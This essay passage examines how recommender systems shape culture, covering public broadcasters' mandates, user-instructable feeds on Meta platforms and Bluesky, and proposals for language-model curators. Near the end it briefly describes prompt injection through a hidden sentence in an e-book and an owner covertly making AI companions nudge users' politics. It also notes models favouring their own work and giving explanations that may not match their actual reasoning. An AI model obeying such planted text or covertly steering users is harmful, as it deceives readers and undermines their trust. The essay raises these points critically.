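In Britain, Benest and colleagues studied how a mandate affects programmes about the arts, international issues and religion on the BBC's iPlayer and three commercially funded services. On each service they created accounts with different viewing habits, and each account watched two programmes a week for three months. One watched only arts programmes, for example, while a "general" account watched whatever the homepage promoted. They then recorded the homepages every day for six weeks.

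For a visitor who had not signed in, 20 of iPlayer's 100 most prominent programmes belonged to the three genres. Channel 4 had five, Channel 5 had four and ITVX had none. The BBC gave these genres far more prominence than its rivals did, but it also had many more such programmes to promote.

Personalisation weakened this advantage for some viewers. The top ten on iPlayer contained three to five programmes from these genres for the signed-out visitor and the three specialist accounts, but none for the general account, which had only followed the BBC's own suggestions. This was a single account, so the exact numbers could easily have been different, but a public mandate evidently doesn't prevent the feedback loop found on commercial services.

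*Recommenders with values*, written by BBC staff, explains that public service values are hard to measure, so the BBC's recommenders had no clearly defined quantity to increase. Expertise was split between editors, who understood the values, and data scientists, who understood recommenders.

### Who decides what is good for an audience

Public goals for culture can be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their supposed good. A viewer who wants football but finds opera near the top of her screen may reasonably ask who decided that she needed it. Commonality is open to the charge of paternalism because it gives a system a higher score for showing people a category whether or not it interests them.

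One reply is that the viewer can scroll past the opera, and that a public mandate states aims she can dispute. A weaker reply is that something has to come first on the screen, and that a commercial feed also steers people, towards whatever keeps them watching. This shows that some steering is unavoidable, but not that the broadcaster steers well. In *Balancing Personalization and Public Values*, a study of news recommendation with the Swiss broadcaster RTS, Rizzo (2025) sets conditions for this kind of nudging. It should serve the broadcaster's public duties, guide users ethically and reduce wider risks by involving people in the design.

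People can only challenge how a recommender steers them if they know it is doing so. In presentation slides, ZDF (2023) promised that whatever it did "must be publicly explained, without any ifs and buts". British practice falls short of that. Benest and colleagues had to copy much of their data from web pages because broadcasters would not open their systems. They want each broadcaster to publish a yearly statement of the principles behind its algorithms.

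Editors can choose categories that do harm even when they mean well. A service could promote "religion" and show only programmes about churches. The audit's sample contained no programmes about Hinduism or Sikhism on any of the four services. Labels can also misdescribe the people they are meant to help. Larisa Mann, a researcher whom Davidson interviewed, gives the example of bounce, a style of music from New Orleans. When it reached a wider audience, some outsiders gave it a name with homophobic connotations, which many of its musicians found demeaning or wrong. Mann wants the people who make the music to help design the systems that circulate it. The University of Exeter reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has also urged broadcasters to let users and wider society take part. Participation makes bad labels easier to correct, but someone must still decide who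 represents the people being labelled.

Measuring a duty may also turn it into a narrow target. The easiest way to raise commonality is to shrink the category, since showing everyone two West African films takes less space than showing them two hundred. An operator could also place two dull films second and fourth on every screen and report success even if the whole audience scrolled past them. ZDF's answer is "One remit, many metrics", with different measures for different uses, and Ferraro and colleagues likewise propose commonality as an addition to existing measures. Several measures leave out less than one does, but people still have to look for what they all miss and be free to change them when they find it.

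A public broadcaster's recommendations can't serve its cultural mandate if the audience goes elsewhere. According to UK Parliament, broadcast television reached 92 per cent of people in Britain each week in 2015 and 54 per cent in 2025. UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) adds that fewer people now pay the licence fee that funds the BBC. Viewers' freedom to leave limits both how paternalistic a broadcaster can be and how much it can give a whole country in common. Better personalisation might keep some viewers, since ARD's personalised lists drew about three times as many clicks as its editors' list.

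The BBC can also publish programmes on YouTube to reach the audience there, and the parliamentary committee expects it to do this more and more. On YouTube, the BBC gives up control over how its programmes appear and much of its access to data about who watches them. The committee wants the government to set minimum terms for such deals, including on prominence, and to legislate if platforms won't agree. Until then, YouTube's recommender determines who sees BBC programmes there, including any that the Charter requires the BBC to make, such as a programme about Sikhism.

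## Feeds that users can instruct

A public mandate gives a whole population some say over what a broadcaster recommends, whereas the large commercial platforms now let each user tell the software what to show. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a post from the account of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that gives a reason for the change. According to the post, the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts the user never chose to follow, and as the apps' predictions improve, "our sense of agency gets smaller".

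### What users can change and what operators keep

On 13 October 2026, Facebook began to let people describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. They can also edit a list of interests that the software has inferred from their activity, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. If someone marks a post "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they disliked about it. Recommendations adapt within the same session, according to Meta's announcement, which Sunil (2026) quotes in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

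Meta still decides how much a request counts. It combines requests with its existing signals (Trattner, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, 2026). A topic that a user adds gets extra weight only for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026). Meta also controls the prediction and ranking steps described in its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

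Instagram has a similar list of topics, which has covered the main feed since June 2026. Social Media Today explains that Instagram's software first fills in the list using each person's past activity. People therefore start by correcting a description of themselves that they didn't write. The system then selects posts "you're most likely to engage with", according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. So someone who asks for more jazz will probably get the jazz posts that best hold attention, which might not be the ones a jazz critic would choose.

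Users of Threads, Meta's rival to X, can instruct their feed by addressing a public post to "Dear Algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television show they haven't caught up on. Each request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals, or what happens when two requests conflict. TikTok lets users adjust how often topics appear and filter out keywords, but Trattner reports that, according to TikTok, the topic settings do not remove a subject entirely.

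All these controls adjust a recommender that the company runs, but the social network Bluesky lets people replace it. Users can build feeds with their own rules and share them, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools for combining topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals. Bluesky still controls the technical access these feeds depend on. Users who adopt somebody else's feed also let its maker decide what they see, though they can easily switch to another.

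In the European Union, users of the largest platforms can also refuse profiling, which is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies this right to every recommender on these platforms. Article 27 requires a platform with several ways of ordering posts to make it easy to switch between them. *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (Mineo, 2026) reports that Australia has proposed a law that would also let users opt out of recommendation algorithms.

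The European right lets the platform decide what replaces the profile. A chronological list of followed accounts would satisfy it, and so would a list of the week's most popular videos. The popularity list needs no personal data, but it could concentrate attention even more, as Music Lab's ranked list did.

### When a request and a habit conflict

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what a feed should do when someone's later behaviour contradicts an instruction. He imagines a person who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both move on, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness.

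The conflict is sharper when the person has said what they want. Suppose Maya sees 100 posts a day, 20 of them celebrity news videos. She asks for fewer, and the number drops to five. But she still watches one in five of these videos to the end, the same share as before. The feed could follow any of three rules.

**Behaviour can outweigh the request.** Suppose each celebrity video that Maya finishes adds one to the number she gets the next day. She finishes one of her five on the first day, so she gets six on the second. If she keeps finishing one in five, the number grows by a fifth each day and passes 20 on the eighth day after her request, even though her appetite for celebrity news has not grown. Similarly, a person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to offset watching one long video to the end.

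**The feed could let the request stand.** Maya would get five celebrity videos a day until she changed the setting or an agreed period ended. Meta's *User Control* lists an existing control with a fixed term, an option to "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days. Under this rule, Maya's idle scrolling wouldn't override her request, but the feed also wouldn't adjust if her interests changed. She might forget the setting and wonder a year later why she never hears about an actor she has come to admire.

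Facebook could keep the number at five for a month and then ask her whether she wants to keep the limit. Her answer would be better evidence of what she wants than how long she watches. But the company chooses the wording and timing of the question. She would answer differently if it appeared just after a gripping video, with "Show me more" on the largest button, than if it appeared while she was adjusting her settings. People who are asked too often may also tap whatever makes the questions go away.

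Trattner would require platforms to honour an explicit pause or removal for its full stated duration. He would let a softer "show less" adapt to behaviour, as long as users understand what it means. That seems too lenient in Maya's case, since "less" would last about a week. If the setting lasted for a fixed term and the platform then asked whether she still wanted it, she could change her mind without the platform assuming she had each time she finished a video. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines already recommend that children's feedback have lasting effects.

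### Which wish is the user's own

These arguments for Maya's request depend on the assumption that the request represents her better than her viewing does. The philosopher Etienne Brown defends a version of that assumption in *Recommended Selves* (2025). He argues that filtering affects people's capacity to be authentic, which he thinks involves at least two things.

One sense of authenticity is acting on desires that a person endorses on reflection. Brown takes this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and wishes she had dared to become a painter, is not living authentically in this sense. Recommenders make the problem worse because they learn mainly from behaviour, which does not reveal what people endorse. Someone who stays on a video for 12 seconds may love it, think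 it a waste of time, or have looked up from the screen because their spouse was talking.

Brown supports this with an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for it, 78 per cent set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept using them until the experiment ended. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. These people evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did.

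The other part of authenticity is self-understanding, which Brown thinks recommenders can help with. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. But people can misread their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative and sees less of her relatives, but the software chose the posts based only on her location. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

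House's story also raises the strongest objection to giving users more control. She would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist, so a feed that relied on her instructions would not have offered one. Her behaviour showed something about her that she could not yet have put into a request. The objection can go further than Brown takes it. Even a wish that someone endorses on reflection may come from what their friends consider respectable. Maya may have asked for less celebrity news because she is embarrassed to enjoy it. If so, her viewing might be a more accurate guide to her tastes.

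Brown replies that a system could describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of the same. That answers the objection in House's case, because she would learn about the pattern and still decide what it meant. It helps less with embarrassment, since Maya might answer as she thinks she should, but the software can't detect embarrassment from her viewing either. Brown's argument therefore supports asking people more than it supports obeying their first request indefinitely.

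### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Many users don't see the value in using controls, according to a 2022 review by Jonathan Stray and colleagues that Brown cites. He notes that this finding applies to older buttons such as "See fewer posts like this". Written requests may attract more people, but there are few figures on their use. About a quarter of participants in the experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed, which suggests that a substantial minority of active users will change a default if it takes one tap.

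There is better evidence that behaviour is a poor guide to people's interests. Facebook asked random viewers of its short videos how well a video matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Facebook's earlier rules predicted a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. Facebook then ranked videos with high predicted interest modestly higher, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent in a test with more than 10 million users.

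These figures come from Meta and describe its own product, though the first is unfavorable to the company. They suggest that asking people can improve a feed without reducing engagement. However, answering a survey gives viewers no control over the result, since Meta chose the question and the size of the boost. More than a third of the new model's predicted matches were also still wrong.

Independent studies have mostly examined small systems that researchers built themselves. In tests of *Bonsai* (2025), a tool for building feeds from written descriptions, people found it natural to start by typing what they wanted. But some had trouble putting their interests into words and would have preferred to give examples of posts they liked, and others already felt in control of their ordinary feeds. *PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of a similar tool on Bluesky. Participants used quick reactions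 to steer while browsing, and written rules when they had something definite in mind. They also needed to see what the system had recorded about them and check whether it had made any difference, because more options alone did not make the tool usable.

A log of past instructions would help with this. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes one that users could edit, with "up" and "down" buttons beside each instruction in case the feed changes too much or too little. Maya could find her request in the log, but she would still have to count celebrity videos herself to know whether Facebook was following it.

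In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with stated values. The participants thought that platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits the platforms' incentives, not because it reflects what users value. The study found ranking by stated values a promising complement to ranking by engagement, although people may be more high-minded about an imaginary person's feed than about their own.

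No outside audit has tested whether requests on the major platforms keep working. Researchers could run one with artificial accounts like those others have used on X. The researchers would give two accounts the same viewing history and ask for less celebrity news on only one. They would then play the same share of the celebrity videos that appeared in each feed. If the two feeds looked alike again after eight days, the request would have had no lasting effect.

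### Everyone's request and nobody's choice

Even if the controls worked perfectly and everyone used them to get the feed they asked for, the public could still end up with a culture that few people wanted.

Feed settings let people say what they want to see themselves, but give them no way to say what they want to be widely seen. Suppose local musicians in a town of 1,000 people need 200 regular listeners to keep going. Nearly everyone likes living in a place with its own music, but each person slightly prefers songs from elsewhere and asks for a feed without local ones. No single request makes a noticeable difference to any band, but together they leave the bands without an audience. If the town had voted on whether every feed should include one local song in twenty, most people might have agreed. A person who makes that change alone gives up a twentieth of their feed and still doesn't save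 the bands.

Other people's feeds also affect what seems normal. A 16-year-old told the Harvard researcher Emily Weinstein, whom Mineo interviewed, that her feed makes it seem as if people are supposed to "get married at 18, have kids by 20". She could ask for fewer such posts, but that would not change what her classmates see or what they come to expect of her.

One reply is that culture has always been the sum of choices like these. Acid house caught on because Phuture made a record and people danced to it, without anyone voting for it. The law professor Cass Sunstein told Mineo that he likes recommendation algorithms and doesn't want to see anything about hockey, Jell-O, Beethoven or Bach. Previous generations were free to ignore Bach, and it would be oppressive to make people listen for the good of the culture. On this view, a feed that people can instruct is an improvement because the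 culture it produces is at least the sum of what people say they want, instead of what happened to catch their attention.

The reply is right that collective control of culture was never complete, and that people don't owe Bach their attention. But it treats the requests as independent choices, even though one company's software interprets all of them. Suppose Facebook's model classed album reviews as celebrity news. Everyone who asked for less gossip would also lose the reviews, and lesser-known musicians would lose publicity in all those feeds at once. The mistakes of thousands of separate editors and shopkeepers partly cancelled out, but a mistake in a shared model affects every request in the same direction. Maya would have little chance of noticing it from her own feed.

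Societies have also never relied on individual choices alone. They have created broadcasters with a duty to support new music and set quotas for local songs, partly because people can want their culture to contain things they wouldn't choose on a given evening. Personal settings don't replace those decisions and can weaken them. For example, a listener who asks for no unfamiliar songs won't hear the music that a policy like the BBC's "New Music First" was meant to introduce.

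Shared feeds like those Bluesky allows could restore some collective control. The people of the imaginary town could run a feed that always included local music, argue about its rules and change them. Subscribers would know that their neighbours were getting the same songs. The feed would bind only people who joined, so it would meet Sunstein's objection to unwanted Bach. But at least 200 people would have to choose it over the default feed and keep listening.

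## Language models as curators that can weigh many considerations

People who write rules for a feed can only include what they have thought of. A good bookseller also responds to things no rule mentions, such as a customer's recent bereavement or a translation that spoils the jokes. Conventional recommenders can't do this, because they mostly work from records of what people clicked, played or bought. Language models can read a novel and discuss it with a customer, so a system that uses one might be able to select works as a good bookseller would.

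### What a system perceives and what it pursues

Whether a system is narrow or broadly sensitive depends on both what it can detect and what its operator built it to pursue. A system can be broad in one respect and narrow in the other, as the examples in the table show.

| | Pursues a fixed measure | Pursues whatever bears on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives little | A bestseller chart | A conscientious editor who sees only titles and sales figures |
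| Perceives a great deal | A language model trained to predict clicks | A conscientious editor who has read the books |

Only the editor who has read the books is broadly sensitive. The editor with the sales figures wants to choose well but lacks the means. The model that predicts clicks has the means, but it is still narrow because what it detects about a book affects the ranking only by changing the predicted chance of a click. It might promote a memoir, even one it detects is dishonest, if scandals attract readers. X's feed is narrow for the same reason, although its ranking model is designed like a language model.

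An operator can make a narrow system less narrow by adding measures, as public broadcasters do, but the system will still leave out anything it has no measure for. A broadly sensitive system can take a consideration into account even if nobody listed it in advance.

### A difficult first novel

Suppose a small press publishes a 600-page first novel. A ferry pilot narrates it in dialect, and readers learn only in the last chapter that he has been lying to them. Of every 100 people who start it, 15 finish, and six of those call it one of the best books they have ever read. Of every 100 who start a typical thriller, 60 finish and one says the same of it.

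A conventional recommender designed to get people to finish more books would offer the novel to perhaps 300 people, record that most gave up, and stop recommending it. A language model with the same objective could read the novel before publication, work out that the pilot is lying, and estimate how many people would lose patience with the dialect. It would use all of this to predict that about 15 per cent of readers would finish, and it would reject the novel before anyone had opened it. This is worse for the novel than the conventional recommender, which would have shown it to those 300 people, about 18 of whom would have loved it and might have told their friends.

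Any single measure would lead to bad recommendations in some cases. If the operator changed the objective to the share of readers who call a book one of the best they have read, the novel would score six times as high as the thriller, and the software would recommend it to many people, 85 per cent of whom would give up on it.

A broadly sensitive system would have to understand the novel and its setting. It would need to recognise that the pilot's contradictions are deliberate, and perhaps that hardly any other novels exist in his dialect. Because difficulty is not a merit in itself, the system would also have to distinguish this book from the many long first novels that are confusing for no good reason.

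A language model that acts as a curator would also have to weigh reasons well, and no formula fixes the weights in advance. The rarity of a book's dialect is a reason to help the book, but a weak reason to recommend it to someone who is exhausted and has asked for something light. The book's difficulty counts against it for that reader, but would count in its favour for someone who wants a challenge on a long holiday.

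The system would also have to account for effects on the culture as a whole. If every reader's software assistant correctly predicted that its reader would prefer something else, the novel would lose its audience, just as the imaginary town's musicians did, and the press would stop publishing first novels in dialect. An assistant that considers one reader at a time could not detect this.

Finally, it would have to detect when its criteria should change. If people began to read the ferry novel aloud in groups, a few chapters at a time, the number who finished it alone would no longer be a sensible test. Judging *Acid Trax* as a bass accompaniment for guitarists would have been the same kind of mistake.

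Human editors rarely manage all of this, and some would have rejected the novel after ten pages. So broad sensitivity is best treated as a standard that people and systems meet to different degrees.

### The case for language-model recommenders

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that recommenders of this kind could replace the present ones, in which they find four faults:

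- Current recommenders depend on mass surveillance, because they infer both what an item is like and what a person wants from records of behaviour.
- They concentrate power, because the platform with the most users collects the most data and makes the best predictions.
- They treat behaviour as if it showed what people value.
- They weaken people's ability to direct their own attention, because training a feed by scrolling is slow and indirect.

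Reliance on behaviour is the fault that most directly limits the range of considerations a system can weigh. Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with better options and enough information and self-control. Some values, such as a wish for public debate that is good for democracy, never show up in behaviour.

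A language model can find out what an essay is about by reading it, and what a person wants by asking. In an earlier essay, *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) called assistants that work this way "Attention Guardians". He compared current recommenders to vampires because they need a constant supply of data about what people are doing. He compared language models to engines that run on fossil fuel because they need vast amounts of data for training, but can then make recommendations without a live record of what everyone is doing.

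Lazar also thought that the best models could identify what matters morally in a situation. He told ChatGPT to act as an assistance robot watching a woman with several shopping bags leave a supermarket and reach for a small child's hand. It chose to carry the bags rather than hold the child's hand. Holding the child's hand might have made both the woman and the child uneasy, but Lazar's description had not mentioned that doing so is intimate. This is only an anecdote, but a curator would also need to be able to act on considerations that nobody had listed.

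The recommender that Lazar and colleagues propose has four parts. It keeps a description of the user's preferences, and of relevant social values, in ordinary language that the user can inspect and correct. It also keeps a record of what the user has seen lately, to avoid repetition. It gathers candidates from one platform or by searching the web, and a language model then reasons about all of this to rank them. An assistant that searched the web could find the ferry novel on the press's own site and keep track of the user's friends on several social networks, so no single platform could keep its users by controlling access to their friends.

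Lazar and colleagues answer several objections. Language models cost more to run than conventional recommenders, but the cost is falling. A system that searches everything might need a central index, which could concentrate power again, but small local models could make the first selection. Lazar and colleagues also cite a study in which recommendations from written preference profiles were about as good as those from matrix factorisation, one of the methods ARD tested on its viewers.

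Lazar and colleagues' answer deals less well with the social side of taste. People learn what to like partly by seeing what others like, and they would see less of this if private assistants fetched everything for them. Lazar and colleagues call this a question of design, but there is little reason to expect a system that mainly serves one person's considered preferences to give that person anything in common with other people. They also make room for social values in their proposal, but leave open who would choose them.

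### Ranking a feed by human values

Researchers have tested parts of this idea by having language models judge posts and then reordering people's real feeds. Because platforms increasingly restrict access, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes, researchers often do this without the platforms' help, using a browser extension that intercepts the feed and reorders it before the user sees it.

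Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the model GPT-4o to rate how strongly posts on X expressed each of 19 values. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, tradition and achievement. Each post receives a rating from 0 to 6 for each value, and each user gives every value a weight from −1 to 1. The ranking score is:

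score = Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

Here *v*ₖ is the post's rating for value *k* and *w*ₖ is the user's weight for it. For example, a post about a promotion might rate 5 for achievement and 1 for caring, while a post about neighbours clearing up after a flood might rate 0 for achievement and 6 for caring. A user who gives achievement a weight of 0.5 and caring a weight of 1 would see the flood post first, by 6 points to 3.5. If the user swapped the weights, the promotion post would come first, by 5.5 points to 3.

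The model's ratings were about as reliable as a person's. Across 4,562 posts, they differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual human rater. In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate varied from 100 per cent for the preservation of nature to 47 per cent for avoiding upset to other people.

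In the second experiment, 250 people could set the weights themselves. They recognised the results less easily as they combined more values, although this decline levelled off. The order of the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

These results show that a model can detect qualities that an engagement ranking largely ignores, but not that anyone has built a broadly sensitive recommender. This ranker takes account of much more than clicks, but it orders posts by a fixed sum of 19 values, none of which is beauty or craftsmanship. A post scores zero whether it lacks a value or attacks it, so a cruel joke and a weather report could score the same for caring. The ranker could also rank only posts that X's algorithm had already selected. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a similar tool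 with 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness, but a novel might still matter for a reason outside that list.

### What happens to people when the ranking changes

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether a language model's judgements about posts could change how people felt about their political opponents. The model checked each political post on X for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers classified a post as polarising if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

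The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved polarising posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept the normal feed. The table shows the effects compared with the control groups.

| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
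|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth equal about three years of the recent trend in American party hostility. They are uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended and did not test how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already faded by then. Time spent on X and the rate of reposting did not change detectably.

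About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. That makes it less likely that their answers were meant to please the researchers. It also means an operator could use a model's analysis of posts to make people's feelings warmer or colder without most of them noticing.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that ran for six months around the 2024 election. The researchers assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged would be valuable to both average Republicans and average Democrats. A third added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum.

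Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being or empathy, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The feed with added news had one of the largest effects on hostility and one of the worst on people's experience. It did not detectably increase their knowledge of the news.

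Whether this counts as a success depends on how much one values a calmer public compared with a pleasant feed. The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own side, which a loyal party member might not consider an improvement. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which outcomes to measure and reported the conflict between them for others to judge. A system that weighs many considerations while running a feed would have to resolve that conflict many times a day.

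### Correcting a system or trusting its judgement

A narrow system keeps people involved because they have to supply what its objective omits. X's staff did this when they gave extra weight to replies between friends. The staff of an online library that ranks books by how many readers finish them could reserve one recommendation in twenty for first novels. Such rules are crude, but anyone can read them and check whether the software follows them.

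A broadly sensitive system would need fewer repairs, but it would also replace the human judgement that went into making them, and its judgement would be harder to check. Suppose it reads 1,000 first novels a month and recommends 50. To find out whether it was right to reject the ferry novel, somebody has to read 600 pages of dialect. An editor who takes ten hours to read a book would need 200 hours to read 20 of the rejected novels. If 5 per cent of the rejections were mistakes, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the editor's sample contained none of them. Even if it did contain one, the editor might not recognise it.

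Lazar and colleagues count a language model's ability to give reasons as a major advantage, because a user could ask why an item appeared and then correct the preference behind it. But they concede that a model's account of its reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. A user may not be able to tell when an explanation is wrong. For example, someone who had not finished a novel might believe the system's claim that its narrator is inconsistent.

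People could keep more control by setting the weights themselves and leaving only the ratings to a model, as participants did in the second experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. But the more values those participants adjusted, the harder they found it to recognise their own instructions in the result. The same difficulty therefore appears on a small scale even when people make the trade-offs themselves.

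Lazar thinks unexplained trade-offs are also a problem of legitimacy. He wrote in 2024 that Anthropic's model Claude learned a list of principles one at a time, without explicit training in how to trade them off. He considers power over people illegitimate on the face of it if the rules that govern them depend on a model's inscrutable trade-offs, which nobody directly controls. He was discussing limits on what people may do with AI, but a curator with millions of readers would have comparable power over which books they hear of, so his objection would apply even if all its choices were excellent.

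Human editors can't fully explain their trade-offs either, which is one reply to Lazar. But that reply works only while creators can take their work elsewhere. A novelist can take a manuscript to another publishing house because an editor's power usually ends at one.

### Disagreement about what is good

Some disagreements about culture would remain however sensitive the curator was. A devout reader and a lover of satire may disagree about whether a blasphemous comedy makes their culture better, without either being ignorant or confused. A system could take this disagreement into account by recommending the comedy to one reader and not the other, and could show a third reader that opinions are divided. But a town library with a single display table must either put the comedy on it or leave it off.

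This limits what a broadly sensitive system could settle, but it could still be useful. People who disagree about the ferry novel could agree that a reviewer misjudged it if he mistook the pilot's lies for the author's errors. Much poor selection comes from ignorance or haste, and a system could reduce it without deciding what a good culture is. Where only a conflict of values remains, the system's opinion has no special authority, however much text it was trained on, and the people who will live with the result have a better claim to decide.

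### Fifty editors or one model

Suppose each of 50 editors has a one-in-ten chance of accepting the ferry novel. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. Now suppose all 50 publishing houses rely on the same model, which has a 50 per cent chance of accepting the novel. The model is five times as likely as any one editor to accept it, but the novel's chance of publication falls to 50 per cent.

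Real editors aren't independent, since they read the same reviews and go to the same book fairs. If the 50 editors amounted to only five independent judges, the novel's chance would be 41 per cent and the model would be an improvement. So the danger of a single taste depends partly on how varied human taste already was, and a model could help a publishing industry whose editors mostly like the same books.

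Language models seem to share some tastes. Stories from the all-AI chains described earlier were far more alike than those from the human chains, at least when the writers began with only a prompt. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite studies in which models' answers favoured Western or left-leaning values. Models' training data also contains much more about famous books than about unknown ones, which could bias them towards fame. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the same unpublished chapter under a famous author's name and under an obscure one.

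Models can also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Poor judgement is a separate problem from bias. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which the models showed poor judgement on open-ended work and did better on clearly defined work such as coding. Given many examples of the group's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean one. These tasks are very different from judging fiction, and the models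 are improving quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. But if Yang's finding holds, better models will not automatically be fairer judges of human work.

Even a mild bias could matter if it compounds. Suppose AI wrote a fifth of this year's new novels, and the curator accepted them 1.2 times as often as human novels of equal merit. AI novels would then make up 23 per cent of the accepted books. If each later year's submissions had the same mix as the previous year's accepted books, AI novels would pass half of the accepted books in the eighth year, though no single year's figures would look alarming. A real market would have other influences, including readers who wanted human authors.

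One remedy is to give different readers different curators. Lazar and colleagues expect people to be able to run capable models on their own devices and instruct them in their own words. The curators would then select for different things, but they might still misread the same works. If a widely used model can't follow the ferry pilot's dialect, it will misjudge the novel for every reader who uses it, whatever their instructions. Models from different developers would help only if they made different mistakes, and they may make the same ones if they were trained on much the same text.

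### Wide perception and bad aims

A system that perceives a great deal can still serve a bad purpose. Piccardi and colleagues used the same classifier to show some people fewer polarising posts and others more. A censor with a good language model would catch that the lying ferry pilot is a satire of the president, which a censor with a list of forbidden words might miss.

A system's owner can also change its purpose after people have come to trust it. Lazar imagines a right-wing billionaire who buys the company behind people's AI companions and has the companions quietly nudge users towards more conservative views. Outsiders could interfere too. A publisher might hide a sentence in an e-book instructing any model that reads it to recommend the book. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Lazar and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no language-model system was immune to it.

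A defender could reply that the censor's system isn't broadly sensitive, because it disregards the reasons against censorship. That is correct by the definition used here, since a system that pursues whatever bears on the choice would have to count a reader's interest in hearing the satire. But "broadly sensitive" then describes only systems that already judge well, and an operator can't make a product judge well just by putting a language model in it. People would still have to find out what a particular system pursues. Talking to it about books would not be enough, because a system built to sell the thriller could discuss the ferry novel just as knowledgeably.

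## Conditions for handing over cultural selection

A hypothetical national library service has 500 branches. Publishers bring out 60,000 new titles a year, and the service can afford 12,000 of them. Thirty librarians choose these books and decide which ones to feature on the website and the display tables. The service wants to give both jobs to an AI system and has two systems to choose from.

The loans system is narrow. It predicts how often people will borrow each title and buys those with the most predicted loans per pound. The reading system uses a language model to read every book, along with reviews, branch reports and readers' letters. It is instructed to build a collection that serves the whole country, so its designers hope it will be broadly sensitive.

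Philosophers and policy researchers have proposed conditions that could apply to handing over cultural selection. Several of them had weapons or tax audits in mind, so their conditions need some adjustment to suit a library.

### Responding to reasons, with someone to answer for it

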